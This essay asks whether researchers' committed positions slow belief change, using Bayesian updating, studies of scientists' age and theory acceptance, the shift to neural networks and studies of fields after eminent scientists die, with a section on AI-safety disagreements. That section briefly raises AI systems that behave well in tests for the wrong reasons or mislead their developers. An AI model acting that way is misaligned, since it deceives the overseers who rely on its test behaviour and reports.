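# How Researchers' Committed Positions Affect the Pace of Belief Change in AI Safety

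## What does it mean for a committed position to slow a field's change of mind?

The physicist Max Planck wrote in *A Scientific Autobiography* (1949) that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that already knows it, rather than because anyone persuades the opponents. If this claim, known as Planck's principle, is right, a field whose senior members have staked reputations or careers on a view will change its mind slowly, and mainly through newcomers. The question has some urgency in AI safety because researchers there disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, many have argued one side in public for years, and each camp accuses the others of stubbornness.

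Planck drew his lesson from a dispute about heat that predated quantum theory. Physicists who called their doctrine Energetics held that heat passing from a hot body to a cold one is perfectly analogous to a weight sinking. Planck thought the two processes were basically different, because nothing can completely reverse the conduction of heat. He believed he had a conclusive proof, but he recalled that his arguments "fell on deaf ears", and they did not prevail against the authority of Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach.

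The episode supports the principle less well than the famous sentence suggests. Planck's view did prevail, but by his own account this was because Ludwig Boltzmann reached the same conclusion from the theory of atoms, and Planck called his own contribution superfluous. A different argument succeeded where his had failed, and he names no opponent whose death made the difference. Planck was also for a time indifferent and even somewhat hostile to atomic theory himself, because he took the increase of entropy to be a law without exceptions, while Boltzmann treated it as a law of probability. He changed his mind in 1900 and adopted Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability, because he needed it to make physical sense of his own law of radiation.

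*A Scientific Autobiography* also records a much quicker change of mind. Planck presented his radiation formula to the Berlin Physical Society on October 19, 1900. The next morning, Heinrich Rubens told him he had spent the night comparing the formula with his own measurements and found agreement at every point. Two other experimenters, Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim, at first thought they had found discrepancies, but they withdrew the objection after tracing it to a calculation error.

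In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn quoted Planck's remark beside a passage in which Darwin gave up hope of convincing experienced naturalists and looked to young ones instead. Kuhn added that Copernicus won few converts for almost a century after his death and that Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory. But he did not conclude that the holdouts were bad scientists. In his account, researchers normally work inside a paradigm, a shared framework of theories, methods and standards for what counts as a solved problem. Their confidence that the framework will eventually resolve its difficulties keeps them doing the detailed work that exposes the ones it cannot resolve. Some resistance from people "whose productive careers have committed them to an older tradition" is therefore an unavoidable part of science.

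Kuhn thought most scientists can be persuaded in one way or another, a few at a time, though some of the older and more experienced resist until they die. Sometimes the change is faster. French opposition to the wave theory of light collapsed when Augustin-Jean Fresnel demonstrated a white spot at the centre of a disk's shadow, an effect that Siméon Poisson, then an opponent, had derived from the theory as an absurd consequence. Counting converts can mislead, however, because Kuhn also remarks that a man who still resists after his whole profession has converted has ceased to be a scientist. A field that adopts this rule will reach unanimity partly by no longer counting dissenters as members.

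The data do not clearly support Planck's claim. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a study of subfields that lost an eminent scientist, notes that earlier tests found little sign that established scientists accept new ideas more slowly than novices do. But the claim needs to be broken into parts before we consider the tests.

### Forms of commitment

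A committed position is a view its holder has a stake in keeping, because reputation, career, income or allegiance depends on it. In 1960, the sociologist Howard Becker explained that such stakes arise through side bets, which link a person's outside interests to a consistent line of activity. For example, the founder of a research programme has a stake in continuing it if abandoning it would mean losing a laboratory or struggling to face old friends, whether or not the programme will work. People often acquire side bets simply by belonging to an organisation, so a researcher may have a stake without deciding to.

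A public statement is the weakest form of commitment. Keeping it takes no effort, but retracting it is harder, and how much harder depends on who remembers the statement and how precise it was. It also constrains only what a person says. Someone may privately doubt a view for years before admitting it, so public statements can lag behind people's actual beliefs.

Years of work make a view harder to give up, because the researcher's skills, equipment and trained students lose value if the view is rejected. This kind of commitment is also the hardest to distinguish from expertise. A physicist who has worked on a theory for two decades has a stake in it, but has also seen it survive earlier problems that an outsider doesn't know about.

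Income seems the most obvious motive for keeping a position, but its effect is hard to establish. People choose employers whose outlook they already share, so their opinions would match their employers' even if pay never changed anyone's mind. To show that pay keeps people from changing their minds, one would need to follow them as their source of income changes, or compare people who held the same view before they took different jobs.

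Loyalty to a group can influence judges as well as authors. When the philosophical faculty at Göttingen set a prize question on the nature of energy, Planck's essay took second prize and nobody took first. The judges objected to his remarks on a law proposed by Wilhelm Weber, Göttingen's own professor of physics, who was in open controversy with Hermann von Helmholtz of Berlin. Planck had sided with Helmholtz, and he believed this was why he was denied first prize, though it also earned him goodwill in Berlin. Accusations of tribal judgement are usually ambiguous, and this one came from a disappointed candidate. The judges may simply have thought he was wrong about Weber's law.

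Researchers' stakes in their positions can slow a field's change of mind even when they distort nobody's private judgement. If a senior researcher reads the evidence correctly but keeps quiet about it, younger colleagues have less information to judge by.

### When is a change of mind too slow?

Calling someone slow implies a proper speed. Probability theory supplies one, at least in principle. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, and updating means changing that credence in response to evidence or argument. Bayes' rule fixes the size of the change, and it is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

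posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a claim against its rival before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if its rival is true.

Suppose the claim is that a certain safety method will fail on more capable AI systems, and an experiment gives a result that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A researcher who started at 20% credence, or odds of 1 to 4, moves to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%. A colleague who started at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, moves to 3 to 49, or just under 6%. An observer who saw only the colleague's change of less than four points would probably call that person stubborn, but both researchers responded exactly as much as the evidence warrants.

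The colleague's low starting point may be well founded, in which case the small movement is correct. If it is unreasonable, anyone who objects has to argue against the prior itself. Weak evidence also justifies only a small movement. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 3, even the researcher who started at 20% should only reach about 23%.

The first researcher would, however, be underreacting if the same result moved them only from 20% to 25%. That changes the odds from 1:4 to 1:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, when the actual ratio was 3. Jumping to 60% would be an overreaction, since it implies a ratio of 6, twice what the experiment supports. A larger change of mind is therefore not in itself a sign of better reasoning.

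All this assumes that people agree on the likelihood ratio, and in a live controversy they mostly don't. The holdout Kuhn describes trusts that the old framework will eventually explain an anomaly. In Bayesian terms, this person thinks the anomaly is nearly as probable under the old theory as under the new one, so the ratio is close to 1 and the anomaly gives them little reason to update. That judgement may be sound or a rationalisation, and their credence alone doesn't show which.

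Small pieces of evidence need particular care because they can add up. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, have a combined ratio of about 6.2, enough to raise a credence from 20% to 61%. Someone who dismisses each result as too weak to matter stays at 20%, even though no single dismissal looks unreasonable.

Someone's failure to change their mind doesn't by itself show that they are stubborn. Comparisons can give better evidence. One can check whether committed and uncommitted people who start from the same credence respond differently to the same result, or whether one person applies stricter standards to unwelcome findings than to welcome ones of equal quality. Predictions recorded in advance are especially useful because they fix the likelihood ratio before anyone knows whose position the result will undermine.

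### Conversion and replacement

A field's opinion may change even if few of its members change their minds. It can change through conversion, in which people already in the field come to think differently, or through replacement, in which people with other views enter while earlier members leave, retire or die.

Suppose a field has 100 people whose average credence in some claim is 20%. Over several years, 20 of them leave, and their average was also 20%. The average among the 80 who stay rises to 22%. Meanwhile, 40 newcomers arrive with an average of 40%. The field now has 120 members and an average of 28%.

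| Group | People | Average before | Average after | Points added to the field's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 20 | 20% | n/a | 0 |
| Stayed | 80 | 20% | 22% | 1.3 |
| Joined | 40 | n/a | 40% | 6.7 |
| Whole field | 100, then 120 | 20% | 28% | 8 |

Conversion accounts for only about 1.3 of the eight points, because the group that shifted by two points now makes up two thirds of the field. A survey that drew a fresh sample each time would show experts becoming markedly more confident in the claim. Only a survey that followed the same people would show that most of them had barely changed their views.

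In this example, the people who left held average views, so their departure didn't change the field's average. Newcomers changed it by outnumbering the people who were there before. A fast-growing field can therefore change its opinions far more quickly than it could by waiting for one generation to die and another to replace it, as Planck described. Departures alone can also shift the average. If the 20 people who left had averaged 5%, the remaining 80 would have averaged 23.75% without anyone changing their mind.

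Evidence may still have played a part when a field's view changes through replacement. The newcomers may put the claim at 40% because they looked at the same results without a position to defend, much as Darwin hoped young naturalists would. Or they may have joined because they already believed the claim, in which case their arrival is evidence about recruitment and little else. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know what the newcomers thought before they entered the field.

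Averages can also hide growing disagreement. The two-point rise among the 80 who stayed could consist of 40 people moving up by 12 points and 40 moving down by 8, leaving the two halves further apart than before. Disagreement that persists after evidence that should have narrowed it is called entrenchment, and it can occur even when the average rises.

### What alignment researchers disagree about

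Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The problem arises because developers train modern systems, largely by rewarding outputs that look right, instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. A system can produce outputs that look right without having learned the intended aim.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. More optimistic researchers expect the work to resemble ordinary engineering, in which people find and fix faults and keep pace as systems improve. More pessimistic ones expect that a sufficiently capable system could behave well in tests for the wrong reasons, and that safety methods would fail when nobody could repair the damage. Both camps therefore predict good behaviour in tests, so its likelihood ratio may be close to 1, which would make it weak evidence for either view. Bad behaviour is more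 informative, though an optimist can still regard it as the kind of fault that engineers find and fix.

Researchers also disagree about how long takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, would last. A takeoff lasting many years would give institutions time to notice problems and respond, while one lasting weeks or months might leave them with only the safeguards that existed at the start. Steady progress beforehand is compatible with either, and because researchers do not agree on what counts as "roughly human-level", they have no common starting point for measuring takeoff.

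The third question is the probability of catastrophe, by which people usually mean human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. It depends on the answers to the other two questions and on what companies and governments do. Feedback on it is very poor, because a year without catastrophe is weak evidence and a catastrophe might leave nobody to revise their estimate. Suppose one view implies a 1% chance of catastrophe in a given year and a rival view implies 0.1%. A year in which nothing happens has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 divided by 0.999, or roughly 0.99, so it would take about 77 such years to halve the odds on the more alarming view.

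Researchers can sometimes answer more immediate questions within weeks, such as whether a current model misleads its developers in a particular experiment. But Rubens was checking Planck's formula against measurements of the radiation it described. To draw conclusions about far more capable successors from an experiment on a current model, researchers have to assume how much carries over, and people who agree on the result can still disagree about that assumption.

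## Are older scientists slower to accept new theories?

The two sides in Planck's own dispute about heat were not divided by age. Wilhelm Ostwald, on the losing side, was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose argument prevailed, was fourteen years older. The sociologist Peter Messeri pointed this out in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), one of a few studies that test Planck's principle on real disputes. In these studies, researchers pick a theory that eventually won, use scientists' publications to work out when each of them accepted it, and check whether the older ones took longer.

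### Tests on evolution, economic history and plate tectonics

*Planck's Principle* (Hull, Tessner and Diamond, 1978) tracked what British scientists wrote about evolution in the ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The few who still rejected the theory after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it, so age predicted who would end up in that group a little better than chance. Among the great majority who had accepted it by then, age had no relation to how quickly they did so. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, slightly overstates the result when it describes the study as showing that age had no influence.

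If careers last about 40 years and people retire at an even rate, a field loses roughly a quarter of its members in a decade. Replacement alone could hardly have produced a large majority for Darwin in the ten years to 1869, so most of the change must have come from scientists changing their minds.

Diamond then asked the same question about economic historians. *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (Diamond, 1980) classified 117 people by whether they had adopted cliometrics, which applies economic theory and statistics to history. Year of birth made a statistically significant difference but explained less than 10% of the variation. That is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.3, which is strong enough to show up in group averages but too weak to predict an individual's choice well. Diamond also mentions an unpublished test by David Levy, on a theory of inflation, whose results went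 against Planck's claim.

Diamond's result is harder to interpret because cliometrics is a set of skills as well as a view about history. A 60-year-old historian might think the new methods are sound but decide they aren't worth learning five years before retirement. Economists' theories of how people invest in skills over a lifetime predict this choice, and it would look the same as stubbornness in Diamond's data.

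Messeri studied how geologists came to accept plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust is made of large plates that move slowly over the mantle. Geologists had been hostile to Alfred Wegener's earlier theory of continental drift since the 1920s, and most still rejected large horizontal movements well into the 1960s. In 1966 and 1967, discoveries on the sea floor and in seismology persuaded many of them. Messeri read the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find the year each began research that assumed a mobile crust. Those who had done so by 1963 had careers nineteen years longer, on average, than those who had not, and the gap was twenty-three years for those who did so in 1964. The gap began to narrow only when opinion turned in 1966, and it later reversed.

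Messeri's explanation is professional risk. While most of a field regards a theory as heresy, supporting it can damage a career, and established scientists can better withstand the damage. Once the theory has a respectable following, the risk falls and younger people adopt it more readily. H. Gilman McCann's study of the Chemical Revolution shows a similar sequence. Between 1760 and 1795, younger authors used Lavoisier's oxygen theory more than older ones did, as Planck would expect. But the first converts, in the 1770s, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier, and younger authors overtook older ones only after 1785.

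The early gap in geology may reflect who felt free to speak rather than who was persuaded. Messeri dated acceptance from publications, and on his own account young scientists had good reason not to publish what they thought. A geologist of 30 who was privately convinced in 1962 but waited until 1967 to write about it would count as a late adopter. The figures are therefore compatible with the young having been persuaded first. There were also few early adopters, so a handful of distinguished senior scientists could produce much of the difference.

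Geologists accepted plate tectonics too quickly for the replacement of older scientists by younger ones to explain much of the change. The physicist James Trefil says the switch took less than five years, and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier says the theory went from speculation to textbook example in a dozen. Trefil credits overwhelming data. But Xavier Le Pichon, who took part in the work, writes in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that the community adopted the theory en masse before anyone had demonstrated it, and put aside a few major observations that seemed to contradict it. This may have been reasonable, given how much else the theory explained, but it means that in the best-known example of a fast conversion, scientists did not simply wait for proof.

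Other work also casts doubt on the principle. Gorham's *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (1991) is named after James Jeans, a British physicist who defended the classical theory of radiation before he accepted quanta. Azoulay and colleagues cite it among the earlier tests that count against the age claim, along with the Darwin study and a 1995 paper by Levin, Stephan and Walker. *How does a new theory come to be accepted?* (2011), by the philosopher K. Brad Wray, reviews evidence that Kuhn was mistaken about the roles of young and old scientists.

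### What else changes with age

The main weakness of these tests is that they can't separate the effect of growing older from the effect of having trained earlier, and a larger sample would not fix this. In a single dispute at a single moment, the older scientists are also the ones who trained earlier. A geologist who was 60 in 1965, for example, had learned the subject when nearly everyone dismissed continental drift.

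How committed a researcher is to a position depends on rank and investment, which usually rise with age but not at the same rate for everyone. A 60-year-old who has moved between topics may have little invested in any one theory, while a 35-year-old whose whole reputation rests on an old theory has a great deal to lose. In a study that records only age, the 60-year-old would appear more committed.

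Messeri controlled for eminence and research interests. Research interests may matter a lot. According to the National Center for Science Education's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, Americans were the most hostile to continental drift, and few North American geologists had research interests in the Southern Hemisphere. The theory answered questions they weren't asking, so a sample of North Americans may tell us about a group with unusually little reason to care about it, whatever their age.

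It is also hard to date when people accepted a theory. Diamond tried to test Planck's principle on marginal utility theory in economics, and judged the result to be of questionable value. He could not pin down the years in which people accepted the theory, and the sample was small. The acceptors were also only 4 to 34 years old when the theory appeared in 1871, so the sample can't show much about whether older people resist new theories.

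All these tests also cover only theories that were eventually accepted. They leave out any correct ideas that senior scientists may have permanently suppressed, as well as the many wrong ideas that they resisted for good reasons. The tests can therefore show whether older scientists were slower than younger ones to accept theories that turned out to be right, but not whether older scientists are too slow in general.

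### Ageing and the uptake of new ideas

Databases of publications let researchers study thousands of ideas instead of one dispute. Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya searched MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, for common phrases of up to three words in titles and abstracts, and dated each idea by when its phrase first appeared. Younger scientists were more likely to work with recent ideas, according to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015). Diverse: Issues In Higher Education quotes the researchers suggesting that Darwin and Planck may have been right that older scientists are slower to accept new ideas.

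However, their result is evidence about trying new things, while Planck was talking about giving up old ideas. A biologist can use a new technique without changing their mind about anything. A student has to choose a topic anyway, so they give up little by choosing a new one.

*Serendipity in Science* (2023) studies the same behaviour using a change in library cataloguing rules, which moved some journals and led scientists to come across ones they had not known. Afterwards, younger scientists were more likely than older ones to cite the moved journals and the unfamiliar ones. The effect was very small. For moved journals, the coefficient was −0.0004 for each extra year of career, or −0.012 over thirty years. The study uses career age as a stand-in for openness, on the assumption that younger scientists have fewer collaborators they are committed to. On that reasoning, age matters mainly because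 scientists accumulate commitments over their careers.

The boldest claim about ageing is more recent. Cui, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, followed 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years and found that their chance of producing a highly "disruptive" paper fell sharply with career age in every field. Following the same people over time is a real advantage, because it does not compare people who trained in different decades. But the finding depends on an index of disruption:

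D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

Here A is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and C is the number that cite only the references. The idea is that if a paper replaces earlier work, people will cite it and stop citing the earlier work.

The sociologists Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that the index captures a change in referencing habits, not in ideas. Suppose only three later papers count toward a new paper's score, and two cite the new paper alone while the third also cites its references. The score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, but nobody would call the paper a breakthrough. The index's country results also make it hard to trust. When Larrègue and Gingras added the missing country labels to one of the original charts,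 Iraq and Nigeria came out as the most disruptive countries, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their articles, against 26.9% for China, whose scientists have about the same average career age.

Cui and colleagues also argued that when the United States ended mandatory retirement in 1994, its scientists began to rely on older literature. The average age of their references rose by about 0.3 years relative to the United Kingdom, and the effect was statistically significant in only two years. Using a different database, Larrègue and Gingras found that the average reference ages for 1995 to 2024 were almost identical, at 9.9 years in the United Kingdom and 10 in the United States.

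Citing older work is a doubtful sign of resistance to new theories. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), which uses a related index, found that among papers with a similar spread in the ages of their references, those citing older work tended to be more disruptive. Someone who wants to overturn a consensus may have good reason to return to work that predates it. The large samples make it likely that older scientists take up new topics somewhat less readily, but they provide little evidence about whether older scientists are harder to persuade.

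### From symbolic AI to neural networks

AI researchers have been through their own reversal, over neural networks, which learn from data, whereas symbolic AI uses explicit rules and reasoning. In the 1960s the most prominent neural network was the perceptron, which had a single layer of processing units. *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) recounts that some highly respected AI researchers declared the concept fundamentally flawed, and may have put others off joining the field. Perhaps a few hundred people worldwide were still working on it in the early 1970s. Multi-layer networks and better computing helped revive interest in the 1980s, and by the end of the decade several thousand people were working on neural networks.

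With growth like that, most members of the field were bound to be newcomers, but these could be either students or experienced researchers who had changed direction. In 1990 Rappa and Debackere surveyed people who had recently published on neural networks. They received 720 replies and classed the earliest quarter of respondents as pioneers. Among the academics, nearly 70% of pioneers had started in the field as students, compared with about 54% of those who came later.

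Younger researchers did lead, though not by a wide margin, and some of the difference may be an artefact. Pioneers who had started after finishing their degrees were about ten years older when they began, so more of them would have retired before the survey. Among the later entrants, about 46% already had their highest degree when they took up neural networks. They were 37 on average, with almost nine years of professional experience. They had changed direction in mid-career, but the survey does not show whether they were converts who had previously thought the approach was hopeless. It also would not have included anyone who still thought so in 1990.

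Rappa and Debackere considered whether students are bolder because they have no reputation to protect, but their respondents' answers gave this little support. Pioneers who began as students mostly described the same motives as pioneers who began later in their careers. Both groups cared more about the intellectual appeal of the subject, and less about the opinions of leading researchers, than people who entered the field later. Respondents were recalling decisions from years before, so their answers deserve some caution, but they suggest that the early entrants were more alike in outlook than in age.

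The decisive result came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet recognised images far better than earlier systems. The methods it displaced at the leading machine learning conferences were by then mostly statistical rather than symbolic. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two of those conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in the decade before AlexNet. For each year up to 2022, it scored how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

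Researchers who had been publishing the most moved least from their earlier work. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with a similarity score about three points higher, and researchers in long-standing teams also stayed closer to what they had done before. Citations mattered much less, since researchers at the 75th percentile of citations in the previous year scored less than one point higher than those at the 25th.

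Researchers who stuck closer to their earlier work did not clearly lose by it. They published more papers, both before and after 2012. After the shift to deep learning, their papers ranked lower in citations, by about 1.8 percentile points for every ten points of similarity to their earlier work. But this gap was close to zero until 2015, so someone who waited three years to see whether deep learning would last lost very little. When Bao and colleagues instead compared matched pairs of researchers, the difference was about one percentile point and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

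It is harder to say how much of the change was conversion. The number of authors from the original group at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Part of this drop comes from the study's design, which required everyone in the sample to have published before 2013 but not afterwards. But those who left were more junior and less productive than those who stayed, and people who had stuck closely to their old topics were no more likely to leave than others, so the change after AlexNet was not due to an old guard dying off or retiring.

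Meanwhile, the topics at both conferences converged on those of ICLR, a conference that deep learning researchers founded in 2013. Newcomers must have written much of this work, because so many of the earlier authors had left. Among the authors who stayed, a growing share of collaborators were new, which makes it harder to tell conversion from replacement. For example, a professor whose first deep learning paper was a new student's idea would look like a convert in the author list, even though the student may have prompted the change.

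The similarity score cannot settle this because it measures changes in topic or method, not belief. Someone who had worked on neural networks since 2005 and carried on would appear to have changed as little as someone who ignored them. Most plausibly, the field's growth supplied most of the new work while many established researchers shifted partway, but nobody has published the before-and-after survey of opinions that would confirm this.

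Academic age explained little about who lost influence. Bao and colleagues found no meaningful relation between citation impact and years since a researcher's first publication, and output rose with age. People long committed to one idea can also change their minds about others. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio stayed with neural networks when few others believed in them, and both later publicly changed their minds about the dangers of AI. Age only weakly predicts who will be among the last to accept a new theory, and barely predicts who will be among the first. In machine learning, researchers' existing output and how long they had worked with the same people were better predictors.

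## What happens to a field after an eminent scientist dies?

When a leading scientist dies prematurely, researchers can observe how the field develops without them. Studies of age and acceptance can't show this, because a field's senior members are usually still there. The timing of a premature death has little to do with the state of the evidence, so comparing fields that lost a leading scientist with similar fields that didn't comes closer to an experiment. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay and colleagues made this comparison for 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003.

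### How the comparison works

The study began with a list of 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of the academic life scientists it could have covered. Scientists qualified if they had exceptional funding, citations or patents, belonged to the National Academy of Sciences or the National Academy of Medicine, or had won certain early-career awards for promise. The 452 who died had all been publishing or winning grants shortly before, and their median age at death was 61. Of these, 229 died after long illnesses and 185 died suddenly. The circumstances of the other deaths were unclear.

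The researchers next defined each star's field. They started with the articles from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, a position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each article, they used an algorithm from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, to find others on similar topics, which together made up one subfield. The algorithm relies on the words in titles and abstracts and on keywords that professional indexers assign. The researchers did not define fields by citations because that would have excluded newcomers who ignored the star's papers.

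For example, the yeast geneticist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in the five years before his death. One, from 1998, was about the genes yeast cells use to form spores. The algorithm linked it to 72 other articles, of which 22 cited Herskowitz's paper and only eight had an author who had worked with him. Subfields of this size are closer to a single research question than to a discipline. The 452 deaths affected 3,076 subfields, which contained an average of about 76 articles by the time of the death.

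To find controls, the researchers looked in the same journal and year for papers whose last author was an elite scientist who was still alive. They kept those with similar numbers of authors and citations and a last author of similar age. The yeast paper had ten such matches, including one on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. This produced 31,142 control subfields. The researchers assigned each one the death year of its match, so that both had the same "before" and "after" periods.

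The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose outsiders' output falls from 1,000 papers a year to 500 in the control subfields, and from 1,000 to 543 in those that lost a star. The subfields that lost a star then have 8.6% more papers than they would have had if their output had fallen as much as the controls'. Output also falls in both groups in the real data, because the algorithm mostly finds articles from around the same date as the original paper, so activity peaks about two years before the death and then declines. A "rise" after a star's death therefore means a slower decline than in the controls.

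The full model is:

expected papers in subfield i in year t = exp[β₀ + β₁·After + β₂·(After × Lost) + f(Age) + δₜ + γᵢ]

"After" is 1 from the year following the death and 0 before then. "Lost" is 1 for subfields whose star died and 0 for controls. f(Age) accounts for how subfields grow and shrink as they age, δₜ accounts for general conditions in each calendar year, and γᵢ accounts for permanent differences between subfields. β₁ captures any change common to both groups around the death year, so β₂ measures the effect of the death. Because the model is exponential, β₂ corresponds to a change of 100 × (e^β₂ − 1) percent.

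This comparison is valid only if the two groups' publication rates would have moved in parallel if the scientists had lived. Nobody can observe that directly, but the rates did move together in the years before the deaths.

### Who published more, and who published less

After a star's death, papers by the star's former coauthors fell by about 21% relative to the controls, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 15%. These counts exclude the star's own papers, so the fall among coauthors is not simply the star's missing work. Coauthors had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields, so together the two changes amount to a gain of about 5%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no gain. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) followed the same pattern. Azoulay described the change as "not a revolution" in the American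 Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019).

The increase among non-collaborators was concentrated in papers that other scientists went on to cite heavily. In their online appendix, Azoulay and colleagues also separated the stars who died suddenly from those whose deaths people could see coming:

| Citation rank of the paper | All deaths | Anticipated deaths | Sudden deaths |
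|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% | 4% | −10% |
| Second quarter | 1% | 9% | −7% |
| Third quarter | 3% | 10% | −4% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 13% | 16% | 9% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 26% | 24% | 28% |
| Top 1% | 38% | 40% | 36% |
| All papers | 9% | 14% | 3% |

The 38% rise in non-collaborators' papers among the top 1% most cited (a coefficient of 0.320) is a large proportional increase in a small number. Non-collaborators had published only about 1.3 such papers in the average affected subfield by the time the star died. Citations are also an imperfect sign of importance. Someone who brings in a technique from a larger field may attract citations from people in that field, regardless of how much the work contributes to the smaller one.

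Sudden deaths should provide the cleanest test. A star with a long illness may cut back on work or prepare successors, so the field can start to change before the death. But the 3% rise after sudden deaths is indistinguishable from zero, so the headline figure of 8.6% depends largely on deaths that people could anticipate. The increase in highly cited papers is almost the same size in both groups, so the evidence that a death leads to more important papers by outsiders is better than the evidence that it leads to more papers overall.

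Most of the additional authors had done little or no earlier work in the subfield. Papers by people who had never published in any of the star's subfields rose by about 12%. Papers by scientists who had already done a substantial part of their work there did not increase, so the star's established competitors did not take over.

Most of the growth came from outsiders with existing careers who moved in from other subjects. Scientists publishing for the first time wrote only about 1% of the articles, and the estimated rise in their output, about 8%, was well within the margin of error. However, students probably played a larger part than the data show. The researchers could identify only US medical school faculty and recipients of NIH grants. They classified each paper by whichever identified author had worked most in the subfield, so a student's idea published with an experienced supervisor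 would count as the supervisor's.

The newcomers worked on the subfield's usual questions but drew on different sources. The number of papers citing no earlier work from the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number that did cite such work didn't increase. The additional papers also tended to cite more recent research. The newcomers seem to have brought in methods and findings from elsewhere, which is one way a field can change direction without its existing researchers changing their minds.

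### Why had outsiders stayed away?

Few of the stars were in a position to keep rivals out by turning down their grant applications or rejecting their papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three had edited journals. These six people can't account for a change across thousands of subfields, and leaving them out of the analysis hardly altered the results.

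Azoulay and colleagues favour a less deliberate explanation, in which outsiders avoid a topic because they don't want to challenge a famous scientist. If so, more eminent stars should deter more people. As this predicts, outsiders' papers rose 13% after the deaths of stars with above-median citations, compared with 4% for the rest. The gap was wider when stars were divided by grant funding, at 18% against 1%. But the pattern does not hold for the most exclusive group, members of the National Academies and investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder. The rise after their deaths was only about 3% and could easily have been zero.

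After a star died, outsiders might still face a close-knit group of the star's former colleagues. To test this, the researchers took the more highly cited half of the stars and divided their subfields by six possible barriers to entry.

| Possible barrier | Change in outsiders' papers where the barrier was low | Change where it was high |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on very similar topics | 22% | 7% |
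| Papers that cite others in the subfield relatively often | 17% | 10% |
| Authors who work in closed groups | 14% | 7% |
| Star's coauthors write many editorials, a sign of influence at journals | 16% | 9% |
| Star's coauthors sit on grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Star's coauthors hold much of the subfield's funding | 19% | 9% |

All six comparisons point the same way, but the evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. The researchers report that none of the first three differences is statistically significant. The fall where coauthors sat on grant panels comes from just 1,552 subfields, and its confidence interval runs from about −23% to 11%. The measures also overlap, since stars whose coauthors wrote many editorials tended to have more coauthors on grant panels. And because the barriers were not random, subfields with high barriers may have differed in other ways that discouraged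 newcomers.

An alternative to the deterrence explanation involves no resistance to new ideas. An outsider might avoid a topic because the star's laboratory is likely to solve the problem first. This would be sensible even if everyone agreed about the science, and the outsider's decision would change as soon as the star died.

Some results in the appendix fit this rival explanation. Azoulay and colleagues compared how recent the star's references and keywords were with those of others in the same subfield. Outsiders' papers increased more where the star had been ahead than where the star had lagged (about 21% against 7% on the measure based on individual keywords). If stars had kept outsiders away by clinging to outdated ideas, the pattern should have been the opposite. But the increase was also larger in subfields where activity had already been slowing (14% against 7%), which suggests that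 some of them did need new ideas. The two results are compatible, because a star can be up to date in a subfield that is running out of ideas. Neither shows why outsiders had stayed away, since the researchers worked from publication records and did not ask anyone.

### The star's coauthors and reputation

An earlier study makes it unlikely that coauthors' papers fell by 21% mainly because the coauthors had supported the star's approach out of loyalty and dropped it once they were free to. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) examined 112 elite life scientists who died suddenly and followed 5,267 pairings of a star with a coauthor. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

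The steepest falls were among coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's, and among coauthors of the most cited stars. Coauthors of stars with good connections at the NIH fared no worse than the others, though they should have if the coauthors had lost patronage. The star's former trainees, who might also have suffered more from a loss of patronage, fared no worse either. The researchers concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas that nobody else could replace.

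After a star scientist's death, coauthors' output fell more within the star's subfields than overall, although the two figures come from studies with different samples and measures. Some coauthors probably moved to other topics, which they could do without rejecting any of the star's views, so the decline is weak evidence that they changed their minds.

In this earlier work, quoted by MIT News in 2008, the researchers also suggested that when one "invisible college", an informal network of scientists working on the same problems, shrinks after a death, another might slowly expand to take its place. They wrote that, seen this way, their work supported Planck's remark. At that stage they had data only on coauthors, so the suggestion was a conjecture. The later study of subfields was the first to test it.

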